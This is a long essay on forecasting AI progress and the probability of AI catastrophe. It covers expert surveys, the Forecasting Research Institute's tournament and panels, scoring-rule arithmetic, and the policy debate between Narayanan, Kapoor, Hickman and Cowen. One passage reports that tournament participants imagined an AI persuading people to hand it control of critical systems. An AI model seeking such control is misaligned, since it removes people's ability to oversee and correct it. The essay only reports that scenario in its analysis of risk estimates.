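Predictions of when machines will match people are an exception, because people have made many of them and a good number have already failed. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 of them in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

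Most of the early forecasts that failed were too optimistic about the technology. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People who have followed the field for a long time have heard many predictions like this, and their suspicion is reasonable.

Since 2016, researchers have also surveyed the field more systematically. AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at the main machine learning conferences when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer in 2016 was 2058. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019, in which the combined answer from new respondents was 2060. Some of the 2016 respondents also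 answered again in 2019, and their combined answer had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The forecast for when AI would have a 50% chance of beating humans at all tasks then moved the other way. AI Impacts ran the next two rounds, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) in summer 2022 and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents. ChatGPT came out between them. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047.

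The wording of the question affected the forecasts even more than the news did. AI Impacts asked other respondents when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning machines could do each one better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Yet the 2023 answer was 2116, 69 years later than the answer about tasks and 48 years earlier than the 2022 answer to the same question.

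The critic is right about this. When two ways of asking nearly the same question give answers many decades apart, neither date deserves much weight. This applies to late dates as well as early ones, so the surveys are not good evidence that human-level AI is decades away.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It took much more work than a survey, in which busy people give quick answers. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy on short-range questions.

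*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people both for accuracy and for arguments that made others more accurate. Participants forecast alone, then in teams with the same type of participant, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading what another team had written. FRI could not wait for the answers to questions about the distant future, and nobody can collect a prize for predicting extinction correctly, so it rewarded participants for closely predicting one another's forecasts instead. This gives people a reason to think hard, but it rewards them for knowing what others believe.

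The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, and three-quarters of superforecasters gave 1% or less. The two groups argued for four months, with money at stake, but their forecasts barely converged. The AI experts also differed more among themselves than the two medians differed from each other, and at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

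Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but by 2025 FRI knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and questions about long texts) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

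| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event given a 9% chance can happen without the forecast being bad, because such events should happen about one time in eleven. Four surprises together are harder to excuse. All four reflect how fast language models improved, so they were not independent, and multiplying their probabilities would exaggerate the error. But however closely they are linked, the chance that all four happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

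Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. So they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

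Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual members of both groups failed to beat the two rules that had outperformed Tetlock's experts, predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI notes that those rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

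### Forecasts since 2025

FRI now asks a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the panel mostly expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of them by 2040.

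A year later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Hardly anyone had expected this so soon, though it doesn't prove the 60% wrong, since 2026 is before 2040. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that in December 2024 over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who sits on the panel and is more bullish than most of its members, had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, but the AI sceptic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

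Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did a little better. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. The heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

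The panel has been moving its dates forward slightly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI reports an April and May 2026 survey about AGI, defined as a system that outperforms even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050.

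The same survey asked for a forecast of a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

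Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. People can solve all of its environments without training, but when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one. A forecast for the rest of the year based on the March scores would have been badly wrong on either setup.

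FRI at first presented one of the panel's answers as a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. It revised its report after *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress would be slow could have given much the same answer if they expected about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

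*AI 2027*, which Deutsch's admirers dismiss as prophecy, has done better than its critics might have expected. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought it more likely than not that superintelligence would take longer. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%, a pace at which a development the scenario placed a year after publication would take about sixteen months.

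*AI 2027* overestimated some developments and underestimated others. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's forecast. Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. One, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Some recent forecasts have therefore overestimated the pace of AI development, though most of the large errors have been underestimates.

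The *AI 2027* forecasters have also changed their dates repeatedly. They pushed them back during 2025, then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought them forward in April 2026 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using an estimate by METR, that AI was speeding up AI research more than the scenario had predicted for that date and was about five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's best human researchers in 2027. Three months earlier, even the forecaster among them who expected the fastest progress had given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

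The critic can fairly cite all this as evidence that nobody knows when things will happen. But it doesn't support the conclusion critics usually draw next, that people who expect fast progress are exaggerating. That assumption fits Simon in 1965, but since 2022 it would have produced worse forecasts than taking the AI companies at their word and adding a few months. The recent misses may also share a single cause, which is that forecasters kept expecting an unusually fast trend to slow down. If it does slow down, they will start to err in the other direction.

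### From capabilities to catastrophe

Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did, and they were also less worried about extinction. But when FRI compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks, the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters had no shared view about extinction, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI do not show that the experts' 3% estimate is closer to the truth.

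A forecaster can correctly predict an AI system's test score by extending a line on a graph. To predict a catastrophe, they would also need to know whether people will give AI systems power, whether methods of control will work, and how governments will react to the first serious accidents. None of the AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has scored so far tested much of that.

A single catastrophe can also change which forecasters look most accurate. In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked nuclear specialists and other forecasters how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The specialists gave 11% on average and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in, say, 2015, the specialists would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues warn that a war at the wrong moment can ruin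 the best forecasters' reputations.

The years without a nuclear war are also weak evidence of how large the danger was. If the risk had been 5% every year, the chance of getting through 25 years without a war would still have been about 28% (0.95^25). The problem is worse for extinction, because anyone alive to check the forecasts will find that it hasn't happened, so the lowest estimates will always look the most accurate.

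Better forecasters may not solve this problem soon. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how well that skill holds up on other kinds of question, including conditional ones, and the most important claims about superintelligence are conditional.

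The record on speed bears indirectly on the danger. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the chance rises to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an estimate of 2% by 2050 without any assumption about speed. Someone who trusts the panel's sense of danger, but thinks it has again underestimated how fast AI will improve, should therefore put the chance by 2050 somewhat above 2%. The earliest of these catastrophe forecasts comes due in 2030, so there is no record yet by which to judge the panel's sense of danger.

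## Whether probabilities of AI catastrophe can guide policy

AI experts give very different estimates of the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, recently put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that another safety researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, gives a figure of about 50% by 2030 unless people deliberately slow AI down. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the 25% chance of extinction within a few decades estimated by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, with its own expert panel's estimate of 0.3% for a catastrophe by 2030. The definitions differ a little, but not enough to explain the gap between 50% and 0.3% by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel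 prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on any of the available estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. They object most to governments using these estimates as a reason to restrict what people may build. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and they don't mind academics or companies doing it.

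### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability only by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Past cases are a good basis for estimating the probability of a coin toss, and good enough for car insurance, where the estimate might vary by 20% depending on the reference class. They are less reliable in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it, though Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations or with countries withdrawing from agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider past cases far less useful for estimating the risk of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents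 that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. They accept that people can learn from past disasters and breakthroughs, but not that these yield a probability a sceptic would have to accept.

Their example of the second way, a theory, is a story in which Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect on a stakeout is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and he only doesn't know which one. Real cases are rarely this simple, but asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the size increases, so they can estimate how often an impact larger than any they have seen will happen. Scientists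 can then use data from nuclear weapons tests, with some physics, to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture around the world.

For AI, the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it, and nobody has a model of these like the one behind the asteroid calculation. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation. The estimates also leave out whether people could control such AI.

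The asteroid example is less clear-cut than they suggest, though. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that astronomers can estimate the chance that a giant asteroid will be on course for the Earth, but not the chance that people will deflect it. The probability of extinction depends on both, so even the best-understood danger involves some guesswork. Asteroids differ from AI in how much of the estimate is guesswork.

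Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe rest almost entirely on guesswork. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found hardly any quantitative models. Some participants imagined an AI persuading people to give it control of critical systems, or cooling the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust the participants' more than anyone else's.

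In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to have been zero all along. For example, early that year astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor put a catastrophe caused by an AI with the wrong goals in this category, but not nuclear war, because more observation is unlikely to show that the chance of nuclear war was zero.

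It is helpful to think of probabilities of AI catastrophe as speculative, but that isn't a criticism of them. The 2% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was speculative too, and the right response was to keep measuring. But nobody knows which measurement would settle how dangerous AI is.

### Whether a track record can help

People often trust a judgement they can't check because the person making it has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for extinction. Apart from the long wait to find out whether a forecast was right, skill at predicting other events may not carry over to predicting extinction. If someone with a brilliant record on elections said, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, that record wouldn't justify preparing for aliens.

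The other reason is mathematical. Very unlikely events hardly affect a forecaster's overall record, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might have a better record than someone who puts it at one in a million, and still exaggerate the chance of every very unlikely event. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event with a true probability of 0.2%. How many forecasts would it take to have a 95% chance that F has the better score?

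The answer depends on how people score forecasts. The Brier score, which Tetlock's team used, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so scores nearer zero are better. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 99% scores −0.01, one who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.6. A forecaster who gave it 0% scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

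Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that telling F from G would take on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect when a forecaster systematically exaggerates very small risks.

Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. However skilled forecasters are, they will score well if their questions happen to have obvious answers and badly if their questions are mostly coin tosses. A fair contest would give both the same questions, as forecasting tournaments do. F and G would then get identical scores on every event with a true probability of 1% or more, and the luck would cancel out.

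Narayanan and Kapoor did not do this calculation. If *e* is G's floor of 0.01 and *p* is the true probability of an event, F and G differ only when *p* is below *e*, which is true of one question in a hundred. Usually such an event doesn't happen and F gains about *e* − *p*, but occasionally it does and F loses a much larger amount, ln(*e*/*p*). Averaged over all questions, the gains are about *e*²/2 and the losses *e*²/4, so F's average lead is *e*²/4 per question, or 0.000025. The variance of the lead is also about *e*²/4, almost all of it from the rare events that happen, so the standard deviation is *e*/2, or 0.005.

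After *N* questions, F's expected lead is *N* × *e*²/4, and the standard deviation of that lead is √*N* × *e*/2. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so √*N* × *e*/2 = 1.645 and *N* = (3.29/*e*)², or about 108,000 questions. Only about 1,100 of them concern events with a true probability below 1%. (Because only about five of those events would happen, the bell-curve approximation is a bit rough. Counting the cases directly raises the total to about 140,000.) The same method for the Brier score gives about 80,000.

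| Questions needed to tell F from G | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, order of magnitude in the essay | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, calculated in full | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same questions | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |

A hundred thousand questions is a lot, but F and G agree on 99% of them, so a comparison could skip those and ask only about the thousand or so unlikely events that remain. It would need that many only because G is nearly right. The true probabilities below G's floor average 0.5%, so G typically overstates them by a factor of about two.

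Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the true probabilities were one in a million, the result would be almost certain. So 300 questions are enough to cast serious doubt on a forecaster who habitually says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, which is the kind of mistake that worries Narayanan and Kapoor.

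Nobody can check for exaggeration by scoring forecasts of extinction itself, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to do the scoring. A critic would have to test the forecaster on other unlikely events, such as coups or reactor accidents, and then assume that someone who exaggerates those also exaggerates the danger from AI. This has the same problem as using a forecaster's record on elections to judge their predictions about aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a track record can't establish who is right about extinction, but wrong that exaggerating small risks is undetectable in general.

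### Learning about large disasters from small ones

If extinction is too rare to test forecasts against, forecasters could predict smaller AI disasters and check their accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) attempts this. Several AI models research and forecast the chance of disasters of many sizes over many periods, and update their forecasts every week. Harford describes a range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. The models put the chance of AI causing the largest of these at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Harford thinks people may learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which they can observe.

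This is close to what astronomers do with asteroids, but it works much less well when people are involved. titotal tries it with terrorism. Researchers have recorded more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the number of deaths rises. If that trend held up to eight billion deaths, the chance of a terrorist attack wiping out humanity in the next 50 years would be three in a billion. titotal advises against taking that number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude, the extrapolation covers seven more, and a slight downward bend in the trend would make the answer a thousand times smaller. There is far less data on deaths caused by AI, and all of it concerns systems much weaker than the ones people worry about.

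Small disasters are more useful for testing forecasters than for estimating the risk of extinction by extrapolation. A forecaster who could predict when AI would first cause a thousand deaths, or how governments would respond, would have shown that they understood more than AI test scores.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who go into AI research already tend to believe that AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the smaller AI safety community, they say, a high "p(doom)", a person's estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters are less obviously biased, but the forecasting hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. Averaging people's estimates doesn't remove a bias they all share.

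These are good reasons for suspicion, but the tournament results don't fit them very well. Forecasters who overestimated AI's power should have expected too much progress, but those in the tournament expected too little, though they may still have exaggerated the danger. The essay, published before those results, also recommended trusting superforecasters over AI experts, insofar as anyone should trust either, but the superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI.

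The logarithmic score severely penalizes forecasts that are too low, so Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind will do best to answer from the higher end. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 30%. Their best answer under the logarithmic score is the average, about 3%, even though they think the risk is probably far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median would be closer to what people mean by a "true belief". But the scoring rule doesn't inflate the estimate here, because 3% is the figure this person should use when deciding what to do, for the same reason that people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

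They mention in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the danger, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside. titotal treats the two sides more evenly, with a list of possible biases that both could accept. People may underestimate the danger because they expect the future to look like the present, as it always has so far, or because they avoid frightening information. A safety researcher may overestimate it because they would rather be saving the world than fixing software.

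The wording of a question can greatly change the probability people give. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked American college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5%. It then asked members of the same group to answer in the form "1 in X", after giving them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen. Percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 100, and the lightning example makes them think of very small probabilities. At least one of the two answers is wrong by a factor of several hundred, and neither wording is obviously neutral.

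Trying to be modest can also lead people to overestimate a risk. titotal imagines asking a friend called Ed for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, and says 5%. Scientists' best estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is 700 times too high. He has treated his ignorance about an event as evidence that it is fairly likely. Some people who give AI catastrophe 5% or 10% probably reason as Ed does, and Narayanan and Kapoor's G, who never gives a probability below 1%, does the same to a lesser degree.

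Breaking an event into steps can also make it seem too unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, given him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 1/64. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than expected, and so more likely to survive the later ones. Silver's multiplication probably didn't allow for this enough. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps to an AI catastrophe can understate the risk in the same way.

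Forecasters also influence one another's estimates. titotal describes a well-known thinker who suggests a 5% chance of some new danger. Others stay near that figure, and 5% soon becomes the moderate view. If the first number had been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the same thing could happen in future tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's forecasts, because everyone will know the published medians from 2022 and can start from them. Agreement among forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, whether the agreed number is high or low.

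### What a government owes the people it restricts

Doctors and generals often act on shaky judgements, so the unreliability of a probability estimate is not enough to rule out acting on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also need a political premise. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law, unlike a betting tip, binds people who disagree with it. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and researchers who would have to give these up could fairly ask for a justification, and a forecaster's feeling that the risk is 5% would be a weak one.

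Most people would accept some version of this. Taken strictly, though, it would rule out much of what governments ordinarily do, since reasonable people disagree about the beliefs behind most drug laws and much environmental regulation. It also considers only one group entitled to a justification. If an AI company builds something that may kill its neighbours, the neighbours are entitled to one too, and the company does not provide it by saying that nobody can estimate the risk.

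Narayanan and Kapoor have since stated the principle more flexibly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but say that it needs a stronger justification than a response to past harm does. The justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive measure would work, or if the burden falls on those not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses. This version is easier to defend, but it makes probability relevant again, because if the required justification comes in degrees, it must depend partly on how likely the harm is.

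### Hickman's defence of the numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, answered the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only vaguer ones. "Very unlikely" can mean one in ten to one person and one in a million to another. A remark by Narayanan and Kapoor partly illustrates her point. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label, which implies a limit of about 0.015%.

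Hickman also values numbers for showing how people would change their minds. In one example, a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The worrier had given such an attack an 80% chance and moves only to 10.2%, while the sceptic had given it 1% and rises to one in a thousand.

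The sceptic's jump is impossible. A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe already includes the cases in which the attack happens, so if the attack has a 1% chance, the probability of catastrophe after it can be at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. The error supports Hickman's case more than it weakens it, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman's main real-life example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade before 2023. Within days the forecasters' combined answer was 34%, by 28 January it was 45%, and on 11 February it jumped to 70%. Two days earlier, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this, because countries have invaded one another many times and the question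 was settled within three months. Nuclear escalation, which Hickman also discusses, is more like AI. She cites the nuclear policy expert James Acton, who compared forecasting it to forecasting the 2024 presidential election using only the results of elections before 1804. He still thought it was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger.

Hickman's defence is weaker where she turns to track records. She suggests that maybe nobody should trust people who are always surprised by how fast AI improves when they call it hype. That is fair about hype, but the results of the 2022 tournament suggest that accuracy on shorter-term questions doesn't show whom to believe about extinction.

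She has a stronger case that evidence could still change people's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this, because few participants in the tournament changed their minds. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, including Hickman, looked for questions whose answers should change those estimates. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and collected 75 questions about nearer events. If people say beforehand how much each answer would change their estimates, they can at least find out what they disagree about, though they may not follow through when the answers arrive.

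### Does unreliability cut both ways?

Narayanan and Kapoor end their essay by advising governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). A reader who commented on the essay agreed that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how the two could then be so confident about what restrictions would do. It wasn't clear to the reader that governments shouldn't restrict AI, though the reader didn't think it followed that they should.

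The essay comes closest to an answer in a footnote. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who use high estimates of the danger to argue for limits on freedom, as some now do, must justify those estimates. The same would apply to anyone who used low estimates to argue for such limits.

This is a reasonable rule about who has to make a case, and it can justify leaving people alone until someone makes a good one. But it isn't evidence that restrictions would increase the danger.

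The claim about restrictions isn't a contradiction, though. People can know that a measure will make something more or less likely without knowing how likely it is. For example, they can know that seat belts save lives in a country that keeps no record of road deaths. But to know even the direction, Narayanan and Kapoor need past cases, a theory or good judgement, and they have argued that all three are in short supply. They seem to recognize this problem in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that the effects of different policies, including doing nothing, are uncertain "not just in magnitude but also in direction", and that limiting who can have powerful AI *might* make catastrophe more likely. This is easier to defend than a claim that limits would probably make catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't give a government much reason to prefer one course to the other.

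### What a policy needs to know

A government choosing a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the danger, and a p(doom) doesn't measure that. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates the value of such a change. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute that wants mathematicians to work on AI safety, though he was unsure how worried to be. If mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, he writes, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The result is the same whether the danger falls from 10% to 9.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so Gowers doesn't need to know how large the danger is. But he has no way to tell whether mathematicians would reduce it by that much, by a millionth of that, or not at all, and he doesn't claim to.

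Another commenter on the essay thinks this problem is worse for AI than for other dangers. With asteroids, people can compare what would happen if nobody did anything with what a deflection programme would achieve. With AI, if nobody did anything, nobody would build it. Companies also work on making their systems obey instructions because customers want that, so it is hard to say what would have happened without work on safety. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may have different futures in mind, one in which governments do nothing further and one in which they do a great deal.

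The unreliability of risk estimates also matters more for expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether policymakers think the risk is 1% or 0.01%. Suppose a measure would remove a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 800,000 lives if the risk is 1%, and 8,000 if it is 0.01%. Either figure would justify a measure that costs a few million dollars, so policymakers wouldn't need to settle which forecast is right. But the difference could decide whether to halt AI development, which could cost trillions of dollars and delay new medicines, and nobody has an estimate reliable enough to settle that question.

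Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that forecasts of what AI will be able to do can guide policy, because people can check them within a few years. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, on a question that tested this with graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% only for the exams, which they thought were a poor guide to real work. They wrote that if they agreed with it as a forecast of human-level intelligence, they would also agree that "managing the safe transition to AGI should be a global priority". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has since used a much more demanding definition of AGI, and the median expert still gave an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, a forecast of this kind could be enough to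 make AGI a priority for governments without anyone estimating the probability of extinction, though they may think this one too distant or too uncertain to count.

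## Whether deep uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to restrict AI based on unreliable risk estimates. Tyler Cowen, who has little interest in better estimates, thinks that nobody can know where AI will lead and that people should build it anyway. He argued this in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, replied that the argument was a fallacy.

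### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen points out that most living Americans have known only a dominant, physically safe United States and no radical change in technology. He thinks this stability has sheltered them and that AI is about to end it. Because they are badly prepared to judge what comes next, he reads most reactions to AI, hopeful or gloomy, as ways of coping.

The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions. It may also have contributed to the wars of religion, and it later spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea of these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era had much idea what coal and oil would do. Cowen concludes that people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, but that no one is good at predicting the later ones. Still, he thinks anyone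 replaying history would choose to have the printing press. He thinks the same of fire, although a worrier at the time could have made an alarming case against it.

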